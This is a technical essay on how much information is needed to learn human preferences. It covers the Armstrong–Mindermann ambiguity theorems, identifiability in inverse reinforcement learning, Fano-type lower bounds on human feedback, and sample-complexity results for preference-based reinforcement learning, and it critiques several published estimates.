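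These theorems assume a programming language in which the operations above are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a c-reasonable language. They concede that some languages aren't c-reasonable, such as one with a built-in command for the sensible pair, and that nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. Still, the operations are so simple that the assumption is very plausible for any language people actually use.

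### The conjecture about the sensible pair

The theorems do not rule out that the sensible pair is itself the simplest. A search for the shortest explanation might then find it first, with the degenerate pairs only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum complexity. They argue for this but do not prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

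One of their arguments is that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include such differences, whereas in the greedy pair the person never makes a mistake. But this shows only that the sensible pair is complex. The policy is complex too, and a short program can have an unlimited number of detailed consequences. If people's actions come from something like goals and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the policy may contain both.

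Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and have failed. This is weak evidence, because physicists haven't found a complete theory either, and few people conclude from this that the simplest theory that fits all the data would be wrong. But the comparison with physics is limited, because a physicist mostly wants to predict events, which corresponds to predicting the policy, and choosing the simplest explanation works well for that. A value learner has to take one component out of the explanation and maximise it, so different ways of splitting the explanation into components can give the same predictions but very different results.

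Their best argument is that people disagree about how to make the split. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If several splits of the same policy are defensible, the policy can't determine which one to use, so someone has to choose. Choosing one of N defensible splits takes log₂ N bits in most cases. This may not be many, since a million splits would need only 20 bits, but a thousand independent questions on which reasonable people differ would need a thousand bits.

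### The shortfall in bits

A pair determines its policy, so a description of the pair is also a description of the policy, and apart from a small logarithmic term

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π).

The last term is the shortfall, the number of bits still missing once the policy is known. The degenerate pairs have complexities close to K(π), so Armstrong and Mindermann in effect conjecture that the shortfall is large.

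The shortfall is a lower bound on the information that must come from sources other than behaviour. The earlier inequality applies with π as background knowledge, so the learner's code and any further data must together supply at least K(p, R | π) bits. More observations of behaviour can't contribute, because the learner already has π. A machine built only to serve the person needs R but not the details of p, so the relevant amount is K(R | π), which may be smaller.

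How much extra information a learner needs to infer preferences from choices depends on whether the mistakes follow a rule. Suppose a learner knows what Ben chose at each of 3,000 meals. To recover what he preferred, it also needs to know which choices were mistakes. If the mistakes follow no pattern, listing them may take 3,000 bits, as many as the choices themselves. If he makes mistakes at random in 1 per cent of meals, about 240 bits identify them. If he makes mistakes exactly when he eats after ten in the evening, a few dozen bits are enough.

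The shortfall for real people could also be modest. A complete policy covers every situation, including those in which someone asks the person, after a week's reflection and with all the relevant facts, which of their choices were mistakes. A program that reads those answers out of π and treats them as true might take only a few thousand bits. Armstrong and Mindermann object that such answers depend on the order of the questions and on how the interviewer presents them, but fixing both would probably add little to the program. It is harder to establish whether the result should count as the person's preferences, and the length of the program has no bearing on that. Even a shortfall of a few bits may matter a great deal, because one wrong bit is enough to reverse the sign of the inferred preferences.

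### What normative assumptions remove

Distinguishing between planner-reward pairs with the same policy requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour can establish. The table applies three of them to Ben.

| Assumption | Pairs removed | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has preferences, and is neither always right nor always wrong | Indifferent with zero reward, greedy, anti-greedy | Sensible, sensible reversed |
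| Ben usually takes the food he prefers | Indifferent with zero reward, anti-greedy, sensible reversed | Sensible, greedy |
| Ben says he regrets the evening cake, and his regret is accurate | Indifferent with zero reward, greedy, sensible reversed | Sensible, anti-greedy |

Any two of the assumptions rule out all five pairs except the sensible one. With three meals, the last two assumptions also determine the reward function, because if Ben was wrong in the evening, he must have been right at the other two meals. With 3,000 meals, they narrow the possibilities very little. If "usually" means more than half the time, assuming that Ben is usually right excludes only about half of the possible reward functions, which is one bit out of 3,000. A stricter assumption, that he makes mistakes in at most 1 per cent of meals, excludes nearly all of them, but it gives wrong answers if he makes mistakes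 more often.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the theorem. In the discussion that follows, a commenter argues that ordinary facts rule out many dangerous reward functions at once. For example, the commenter says, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has shown that they don't have the reversed preferences. Armstrong replies that rejecting any specific reward function takes at most one bit, but that reaching the sensible one takes "huge amounts of information" because so many wrong ones are simpler.

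The disagreement is partly about whether to count the reward functions an assumption rules out or the bits of information it supplies. One assumption can rule out any number of reward functions. But if it takes ℓ bits to state, it can reduce K(R | π) by at most about ℓ bits, because the assumption and the remaining information needed to specify R together form a description of R. If K(R | π) is a million bits, no short list of plausible principles can supply them. If it is a few thousand, a short list could, and the paper with Mindermann expresses the hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. Neither side has an estimate of K(R | π) for a real person.

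*Normative assumptions*, a post on regret, shows that a strange explanation of behaviour can survive an added assumption. Suppose someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the phone. If such statements are accurate, they prefer the sword. But they could still be completely anti-rational, wanting the sword and wanting to lie about it, but failing to lie. Observing whether they tried to get the sword helps, unless they are rational when they pursue gifts and anti-rational when they talk about them. That kind of planner takes longer to describe, so simplicity begins to favour the sensible explanation. However, people also say they are happy with a present because a formal relative is listening. A rule for when to believe them adds more bits to the description, and without one the learner must again guess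 which statements are sincere.

### Asking people and looking inside them

Asking people about their preferences and mistakes yields information, but a learner can use it to supply the missing bits only if it assumes something about how the answers relate to the truth. A companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers training a system on a large set of human statements, with labels for those that are lies or half-truths. The labels are human statements too. If speakers can be mistaken about their own values, labellers can be mistaken about the speakers, and adding another layer of labels introduces the same problem again.

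The same post discusses why people regard the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices as a bias. In one example, a buyer in a quiet room offers more after hearing a high random number. In a second, the buyer offers more after a compliment from the seller than after an insult, and in a third, the compliment or insult is broadcast to the world. The post classifies the response to the random number as a bias and the response to the broadcast as perfectly rational, with the response to the private insult somewhere in between. The change in price could be the same in all three cases, so the classification depends on whether people think the cause is something a person may reasonably care about, and a list of such things is already part of a value specification. Armstrong's later research agenda, as *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises it, starts from simple comparisons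 tied to the mental model a person was using at the time. It then sorts these comparisons into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down.

Information about the brain might also help, since two people with the same policy can compute it differently. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, Alice, calls with a full house that only four tens can beat. She might want to win the money. Or she might be attracted to her opponent, Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These two reward functions are opposites. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she is trying to lose to him. But this inference depends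 on knowing that a particular quantity in her brain is an estimate of her chance of winning, and neural activity isn't labelled with what it represents.

Even a fully labelled algorithm may not be enough to reveal an agent's preferences. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody outside presses a switch, then presses another button until the switch is pressed again. Even with its program fully known, the agent might want to press the first button, with the switch acting as a kind of coercive brain surgery. It might have wanted to press the second all along, with the switch freeing it from a constraint, or the switch might change what it enjoys.

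*Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: black-box knowledge of the policy; white-box knowledge, which adds the internal mechanism; and structured white-box knowledge, which also labels which parts are beliefs or preferences. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes once asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function from brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. That function would have to supply whatever missing information the mechanism doesn't.

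### Learning the biases together with the rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a machine could learn the planner and the rewards together. The demonstrators were computer programs, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Each demonstrator moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The six types of demonstrator included an optimal one, a short-sighted one and an overconfident one that underestimated the risk of slipping, and each type had a version with random noise. A neural network served as the planner.

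They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids, which rules out many strange planners but not sign reversal. So they added a further assumption in each of two versions. One learner received the true rewards for 7,000 grids, used them to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. The other received no rewards. It started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent on 7,000 simulated grids, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour on 8,000 grids.

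Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The average over the twelve demonstrators was 89.5 per cent for the learner with known rewards and 86.4 per cent for the one that started from an optimal planner. Assuming noisy rationality, where better actions are more likely, gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0 per cent.

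Without the optimal starting point, joint learning earned 2.6 per cent. Yet on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent with the starting point. As one would expect from the theorems, it had found a pair that predicted behaviour better but whose reward function was nearly worthless.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much information it takes to specify the assumptions. At least half of the squares on each grid were free of walls, so stating where the seven rewards lie takes at least 34 bits per grid, and the 7,000 grids with known rewards supplied well over 200,000 bits that did not come from behaviour. The other learner did almost as well without those bits by assuming that demonstrators are nearly optimal, which takes a short piece of code. These amounts were sufficient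 for these particular methods, and the assumption worked because it was roughly true of these demonstrators.

Shah and colleagues were less optimistic. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as an approximate planner, because an exact planner reached 98.1 per cent with the optimal demonstrator and the learner with known rewards reached only 86.9. Their full results are more favourable to learning. Across the six demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averaged 96 per cent and the learner with known rewards averaged 87. With noise, the exact planner fell to 48 per cent and the learner reached 92.

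Later work still has to assume something about the planner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the preferences of language models in repeated games, together with a few parameters for how they decide: how much they discount the future, how precisely they choose, how often they repeat themselves or lapse, and how often they look only one step ahead. The method keeps track of cases where a preference and a quirk explain the same choice, but a mistake that the parameters don't cover will tend to look like a preference. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead ran studies to test whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that fits the model the learner assumes.

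### Ambiguities that more data can remove

Other ambiguities remain even when the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann regard one as harmless, since adding a constant to all rewards or doubling them doesn't change which behaviour is best. Another arises because the learner has seen the person in too few environments.

Suppose every path from someone's front door leads to the park. A reward of 10 for leaving the house and a reward of 10 for reaching the park give the same total for every walk, so no record of these walks can distinguish them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result for a noisily rational person in a fixed environment. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only through such transfers of reward between earlier and later situations, known as potential shaping, or in situations that never occur. *A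 Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that no estimator can distinguish such reward functions, because the data look the same under each. Researchers often make the answer unique by choosing one function by convention, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a way to do so, but the convention adds no evidence that the chosen function is the true one.

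Observing people in different environments adds evidence. If the council opens a path to the beach, someone who only wants to get out of the house will use it about as often as the existing paths, while someone who wants to go to the park will use it less often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a theorem that if environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the learned reward function is guaranteed to carry over to new settings, even if the learner hasn't identified it completely. A partial answer is enough for some purposes. The method in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward function that leads to nearly the same best responses, and it also relies on players being approximately optimal.

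Mistakes can even make preferences easier to identify, if the learner knows what kind of mistakes they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two prizes is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the prizes. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger prize. Noise can also help. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) examines experiments in which people see a sample and say which of two cages it came from. If they choose without noise, a continuous range of beliefs is consistent with the best possible choices. If their choices are noisy and the experimenter varies the initial odds widely enough, the choices identify their beliefs.

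*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers can never realistically remove all ambiguity about preferences, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an agent's model of the world is ambiguous too. The same behaviour may fit several accounts of the agent's causal beliefs, and these can imply different actions once the environment changes.

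Anyone collecting data needs to distinguish gaps that more of the same data will fill from gaps that it won't. *Data for IRL*, which summarises a summer research project on the data that inverse reinforcement learning needs, gives examples of both. In one, the record of a journey stops early, and the traveller could be heading for any of six places. At most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information is missing, and the learner can get it by watching until the traveller arrives. Similarly, what someone says about nuclear disarmament reveals little about how they weigh freedom against safety in a pandemic, but records from other contexts can fill the gap. If people's values change, the learner needs recent records. It can also use other people's records, because many values are widely shared.

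More records don't help if they all omit the same relevant fact. In one example, an agent has to fetch a key from one corner before it can open a chest in another. If the data don't show whether the agent has the key, a standard method assigns reward to the route itself. A million more journeys would only increase its confidence in this error. Recording whether the agent has the key would fix this, but someone first has to realise that the key matters.

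False beliefs are harder still, because they are not visible in the environment. Someone who walks the long way to work may not know about the shortcut. A learner whose model allows for ignorance can test this by showing the person a map and seeing which way they go next. If the person switched to the shortcut, a learner whose model leaves out beliefs would infer that they no longer liked the long way.

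## Statistical lower bounds on answers and demonstrations

Suppose the learner has the right model of how a person's preferences lead to their answers, including how often the person makes mistakes. It still has to infer the preferences from noisy answers, and no learner can do so reliably with fewer than a certain number of answers.

### Fano's inequality

The usual way to calculate this minimum is an inequality that the information theorist Robert Fano proved in the early 1950s. Suppose that one of M reward functions is the true one, that all M are equally likely, and that the learner must pick the true one with a probability of error of at most δ. At the start, its uncertainty is log₂ M bits. After n answers it makes its choice, and someone who knows the truth could then correct it in two steps. The first step takes one bit, to tell the learner whether it chose correctly. The second names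 the true function, which takes at most log₂ M bits, but this step happens only when the learner was wrong, which is at most a fraction δ of the time. The uncertainty that remains after n answers is therefore at most 1 + δ log₂ M bits on average. If each answer carries at most C bits, the n answers removed at most nC bits, so

log₂ M − nC ≤ 1 + δ log₂ M,

and therefore

n ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ M − 1) / C.

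C is the channel capacity, the most information that one noisy answer can carry. The bound applies to every learner, regardless of its computing power, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

If the answer to any yes/no question is right with the same probability p, its capacity is one bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For p = 0.75, the entropy is 0.81 bits, so the capacity is 0.19 bits. A learner then needs at least 105 answers to find a person's ranking of ten dishes with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, compared with 22 when the answers are always right.

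For a value specification of one megabyte, M is 2 to the power of 8 million. With a 1 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 42 million comparisons. A person who made one comparison every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take about 40 years to finish.

A theorem known as the strong converse shows that a learner with noticeably fewer than 42 million answers would almost certainly fail, so tolerating a 50 per cent chance of error doesn't halve the requirement. Fano's inequality gives a bound of only 21 million in that case because it is weak when δ is large. Repeating each question doesn't help either. The majority of three independent answers to the same question is right 84 per cent of the time and carries 0.37 bits, whereas answers to three different questions can carry up to 0.57 bits in total. Besides, someone asked the same question three times is likely to make the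 same mistake each time.

The figure of 42 million assumes that all 8 million bits matter and that none can be inferred from the others, which nobody has shown for human preferences. When an approximation is enough, the rate-distortion function R(d) replaces log₂ M. Describing a thousand independent traits to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes 3,300 bits, and therefore at least 17,600 comparisons at 0.19 bits each. For ten traits the minimum is 176, fairly close to the 150 comparisons after which, according to *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the predictability of ten-dimensional values should level off.

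### How much an answer tells the learner

A person's overall accuracy doesn't determine the capacity, because error rates vary between questions. People rarely choose the worse of two options when the difference is large, but they choose almost at random when it is tiny. If someone answers half the questions perfectly and the other half at random, 75 per cent of the answers are right, and the average capacity is half a bit per question, provided the learner knows which questions are which.

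Easy questions can also provide little information, because the learner can often predict the answer. An answer has high mutual information with the person's preferences only if the learner can't predict it now but could given those preferences. If the person likes both options almost equally, the answer is hard to predict even given their preferences, so it also provides little information.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner would like it to merge into traffic, with all speeds between 20 and 30 miles per hour equally likely at first. A learner that only tries to halve the range might ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which hardly anyone could answer. Their method instead chooses the question that gives the most information under a model of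 the person's mistakes. Here, asking about 22 and 28 would be better. If the owner picks whichever speed is nearer to their favourite, this question also divides the range at 25, and most people could answer it.

Sometimes a learner can't avoid asking people to compare nearly equal options. An answer that is right 51 per cent of the time carries only 0.00029 bits, so it takes about 3,500 such answers to supply one bit. This is the main reason many formulas for the number of answers contain 1/ε², where ε is the error the learner may make. Halving ε then quadruples the number of answers. If people instead made mistakes at the same rate on every question, a good learner would need only a few more answers per unknown quantity to halve ε.

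### Demonstrations and free text

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and a choice of the best of eight carries at most three. A demonstration can carry far more. A record of 100 moves, each in one of four directions, can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, so it can carry up to 200 bits. In practice it will carry much less, because most moves are predictable from the ones before. For example, someone who has walked halfway to a door will probably walk the rest of the way.

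Bıyık and colleagues regard demonstrations as more informative than comparisons but less reliable. Steering a robot arm with many joints is difficult, so the movement a person demonstrates may not be the one they wanted. They also cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. They prove that, in their framework, the learner gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards. It can then choose questions to fill the gaps left by the demonstrations.

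Free text can also carry more information than a comparison, because there are far more possible paragraphs than answers to a yes/no question. Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, 8 million bits would take about 1.4 million words, or some fifteen novels, if everything in them were informative about the writer's preferences. Writing that much would still be far less work than making 42 million comparisons.

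A writer can also mention things the learner would not have thought to ask about. "I can't eat peanuts" settles every choice between a dish with peanuts and one without, whereas a learner that only compared pairs of dishes might take a long time to notice the pattern. However, the sentence is only this useful if the learner's background knowledge θ includes which dishes contain peanuts.

Fano's inequality also applies to demonstrations and text. They increase C, so the learner needs fewer of them, but together they must still supply roughly log₂ M bits.

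### From a billion numbers to a few weights

M depends on what the learner can assume about preferences in general. Economists have studied the case in which it can assume almost nothing. Thirty goods can form 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) bundles, including the empty one. If goods can affect each other's value in any way, as a left shoe affects the value of a right shoe, the value of one bundle doesn't follow from the values of the others, so a complete valuation takes about a billion numbers.

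Assuming that adding a good never makes a bundle worse does surprisingly little to reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose every bundle of fewer than 15 goods is worth nothing and every bundle of more than 15 is worth one pound. Each bundle of exactly 15 goods may then be worth either nothing or one pound, whatever the others are worth. There are 155,117,520 of these bundles, and the value of each is a separate yes/no fact. At 0.19 bits per answer, a learner would need over 800 million answers to learn all the values.

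In 2006 Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal used this kind of construction to prove that finding the most valuable way to divide goods among people can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods. The bound is for the worst case, with no restrictions on people's preferences over bundles. So even asking only what is relevant to the decision can require exponential communication, as a full description does.

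Preferences with a simple structure can be described with far fewer numbers. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, 30 numbers are enough. If every pair of goods can also have a bonus or penalty, the total is 465. The figure of a billion applies to the class of all possible preferences, so it gives no lower bound for people whose preferences are known to be more regular.

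The most common assumption in the theory of learning from preferences is a linear reward model. It describes each situation by d features, such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the learner only has to find the d weights. This assumption removes much of the learning problem, because someone has already decided which features matter. If a person cares about something the features leave out, further answers won't reveal it.

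### Rates for linear reward models

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a machine tries two courses of action and a person says which is better. The machine has to learn both what the person wants and how its environment responds to its actions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, prove a lower bound on the machine's regret over K rounds of this kind. The regret adds up, for both courses of action in every round, how far above one half the chance is that the person would have preferred the best policy instead. For any algorithm, there is some linear environment and some linear preference function for which the regret is at least proportional to

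(d_P + d) √K,

where d is the number of preference features and d_P is the number of features that describe how the environment behaves. The average regret per round can therefore fall below ε only if K is at least proportional to (d_P + d)²/ε². With ten times as many features of both kinds, the minimum number of rounds is a hundred times higher.

Chen and colleagues derive this bound from a simpler problem, in which a person marks each course of action as good or bad. An algorithm designed for comparisons can also solve this problem if the marks on two courses of action are converted into a comparison, with ties broken by a coin toss. A lower bound for the simpler problem therefore also holds for comparisons. They also give an algorithm whose regret exceeds the lower bound by only logarithmic factors and the square root of the number of steps per round, so the necessary and sufficient amounts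 of data are close in this setting.

However, the theorem counts the machine's losses during learning. A robot that practises in an empty car park and has to perform well only afterwards may need fewer answers, because its bad attempts don't matter. The bound also includes losses that come from not understanding the environment, which are unrelated to the person's preferences.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate learning about the environment from learning human preferences. Their machine first explores without human feedback until it has an accurate model of the environment. It then uses this model to choose pairs of policies whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered, and it records what happens when it follows each policy. People compare the recordings only after all of them have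 been made. The machine then finds the feature weights that best explain the comparisons and computes the best policy for those weights. Since it chooses all the pairs before it receives any answers, it can show the same recordings to someone else and learn that person's preferences without exploring again.

With high probability, the final policy is within ε of the best one if the number of human answers is of the order of

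κ²d²/ε²,

where κ, explained below, measures how hard it is to judge the size of a reward difference from people's choices. This leaves out logarithms and factors for the number of steps and the sizes of the features and weights. The number of states, the number of actions and the rules of the environment don't appear in the formula. An earlier method that Zhan and colleagues use for comparison needed a further |S|²|A|d/ε² human answers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and κ = 5, this extra term is 40,000 times as large as κ²d²/ε². The machine still has to explore about as much as before, but nobody has to judge what it does while it explores.

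In the full formula, the number of answers still grows with the fifth power of the number of steps in each course of action. The formula gives a sufficient number of answers, so it shows that a complicated environment need not increase the number of human answers, but it does not establish the minimum a learner needs.

The factor κ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing the better option rises along an S-shaped curve as the difference in reward grows. When the difference is large, the curve is almost flat. Someone who prefers one holiday to another by 10 units makes the wrong choice about once in 22,000 times, and someone who prefers it by 11 units makes even fewer mistakes, so distinguishing the two people takes a huge number of answers. If rewards can differ by at most 1 unit, κ is about 5, but if they can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000 and κ² is nearly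 500 million.

Zhan and colleagues show that κ can be much smaller if people compare single actions in the same situation, since one action usually makes less difference than a whole course of action. But their result assumes that people judge each action by the outcome if every later action were optimal. A chess grandmaster might be able to judge a move this way, but few people can judge a career decision like that.

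A machine can also get by with fewer answers if it asks only when it is unsure. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give an algorithm that draws pairs of reward functions at random from those still plausible. It asks the person to compare two courses of action only if the two functions disagree enough about how much better one course is than the other. The algorithm is guaranteed to ask at most on the order of d⁴/ε² questions, multiplied by a factor for how hard the rewards are to estimate, where ε is now the level of disagreement at which it asks. This bound grows faster with d than the d² of Zhan and colleagues, and Wu and Sun say its dependence on d may be loose, so these exponents partly reflect the methods and proofs.

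They also quote a lower bound by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues on the number of answers needed. Any algorithm whose expected regret over T rounds is at most of the order of T^(1−β), for some positive β, must in some cases ask at least of the order of T^(2β) questions. Ignoring constant factors, an average regret of about 3 per cent per round over a million rounds then requires around 1,000 questions, and an average regret of 0.1 per cent requires around a million. Even if the learner chooses its questions cleverly, the number it needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the average regret per round.

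### The claim of 20 billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* takes its figure of 20 billion from a 2004 paper on apprenticeship learning by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. In apprenticeship learning, a machine watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert without knowing the reward function. Their formula for the number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

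Here k is the number of features (each between 0 and 1), ε is how far the machine may fall short of the expert, and δ is the probability that it does worse than that. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so the machine effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With 1,000 features and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 2 billion × ln 40,000, or about 21 billion demonstrations, which matches the claim.

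The k in front of the logarithm comes from the way the proof measures errors. For each feature, the machine adds up how much of it the expert obtains, with later amounts discounted, and averages these totals over the demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the average for one feature is off by more than τ to

2 exp(−2mτ²(1 − γ)²).

Abbeel and Ng require the straight-line distance between the estimated and true totals, across all k features, to be at most ε/2. They guarantee this by estimating each feature's total to within ε/(2√k). Substituting this for τ, and multiplying the probability by k because any of the features might be off, gives their formula. The argument does not show that a learner with fewer demonstrations would fail.

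Their own assumptions allow a much smaller number. They assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. An error of ε/2 in every feature total can then change the estimated value of a policy by at most ε/2, whether there are ten features or a thousand. So it is enough to estimate each total to within ε/2. The machine can then choose the policy whose totals are closest to the expert's estimated totals, judged by the feature with the largest difference. The expert's own policy differs from the estimates by at most ε/2 on every feature, so the chosen policy does too, and its value is within ε of the expert's. This takes

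m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, in which k appears only inside the logarithm. A 2007 method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which treats apprenticeship learning as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights, also has a guarantee that depends on k only logarithmically.

| Features (k) | Discount factor (γ) | Abbeel and Ng's formula | With k only in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
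| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 212 million | 212,000 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 120 million | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 21 billion | 21 million |

Having ten features instead of a thousand reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 177 in Abbeel and Ng's formula, but by a factor of only 1.8 when k, the number of features, appears only in the logarithm. Human values may still have few dimensions, but this calculation gives almost no support to the post's claim that a machine can feasibly learn them from demonstrations only if they do.

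The post also mistakenly describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent. ε has the same units as the total discounted reward, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so 0.1 is only a tenth of 1 per cent of the maximum. A tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum corresponds to ε = 10. With that value, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features. The version with k only in the logarithm gives about 2,100, which is still sufficient and is ten million times smaller than the post's figure.

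A lower bound for the same problem would have to come from an argument like Fano's. Suppose a learner needs 3,300 bits to determine a thousand weights well enough, and each demonstration has 100 moves with four options, so it carries at most 200 bits. The learner then needs at least 17 demonstrations. The true requirement is surely higher, since real demonstrations are far too predictable to carry 200 bits each. But 17 is so far below 20 billion that the original figure establishes little about how many demonstrations are necessary.

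The guarantee also concerns how well the machine performs, and it could hold even if the machine never identified the true reward function among the many that fit the demonstrations. The standard of success is the expert's own performance, mistakes included, so the guarantee doesn't ensure anything better. That may be fine for someone who wants a machine that drives as well as they do, but it isn't an estimate of how much data it takes to learn human values.

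### Agreement on many objectives

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people or machines must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applies it to a group of N agents, human or artificial, that must agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns every state of a task a number between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and possibly different prior beliefs, and they exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. The agents are perfectly rational, want to agree and have unlimited computing power.

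Nayebi's lower bound is that in some cases any protocol needs at least of the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. In the proof, each agent has a private whole number drawn at random from a large range, and the objective is proportional to the sum of the numbers. Suppose one agent sends another t bits about its number. These bits can distinguish only 2^t parts of the range, so the chance that the two then agree to within ε is at most 2ε × 2^t. They must therefore exchange at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.6 bits per objective. The numbers for different objectives are independent, so the requirements add up.

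For one person and one machine, this is a modest amount. A thousand objectives require about 5,600 bits, or 700 bytes, and a million require about 700 kilobytes. The requirement becomes enormous only if the number of objectives does. The proof also assumes that nothing the agents learn about one objective helps with another, so the construction doesn't describe a person whose views on a million questions follow from a few hundred principles that the machine already understands.

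The factor N² doesn't seem to follow from the proof, which adds up the requirement over all pairs of agents even though one message can help many pairs. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so at 5.6 bits per pair the total for one objective would be 2.8 million bits. But if the agents pass a running total around a ring, rounded finely enough, and then pass the final total around again, they can agree to within 0.01 using about 52,000 bits. This problem doesn't affect the case of two agents, but it weakens the claim about large groups.

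Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) on the number of messages needed for agreement, where D is the number of states in the largest task. A task with 30 yes/no features has about a billion states. But the lower bound doesn't depend on D, and an upper bound doesn't show that every protocol needs that many messages, so the two bounds don't establish Nayebi's conclusion that alignment is impractical when the task space is exponentially large. Scott Aaronson had already proved that two agents with the same prior beliefs can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. Differing priors may make the size of the task matter, but the lower bound can't establish this because its construction gives all the agents the same prior.

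### Human judgement as a limited channel

People may fail to pass on their values even when the questions are good. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as two stages. A person first forms a judgement, which captures only part of what they value, and then expresses it as a rating or a choice, which captures only part of the judgement. The information that reaches the machine can't exceed the capacity of either stage.

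Cao combines this model with Fano's inequality. The proof uses M possible targets, each with an action that suits it. An action that suits one target has a loss of at most ε for that target and at least ε + Δ for all the others. When the capacity is C bits, the machine's average loss is then at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

or zero if this is negative. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that, with the capacity and the complexity of the values fixed, more labels alone can't get past this floor.

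The size of the lower bound depends on which targets the proof uses. Suppose they are all 3,628,800 orders of ten dishes, and the loss is the fraction of the 45 pairs that the machine puts in the wrong order. Two orders may differ in only one pair, so Δ is 1/45. The formula then gives a lower bound of at most about 2 per cent, even for a machine that has received almost no information, although guessing at random would get half the pairs wrong on average. Choosing fewer orders that differ more increases Δ but reduces log₂ M.

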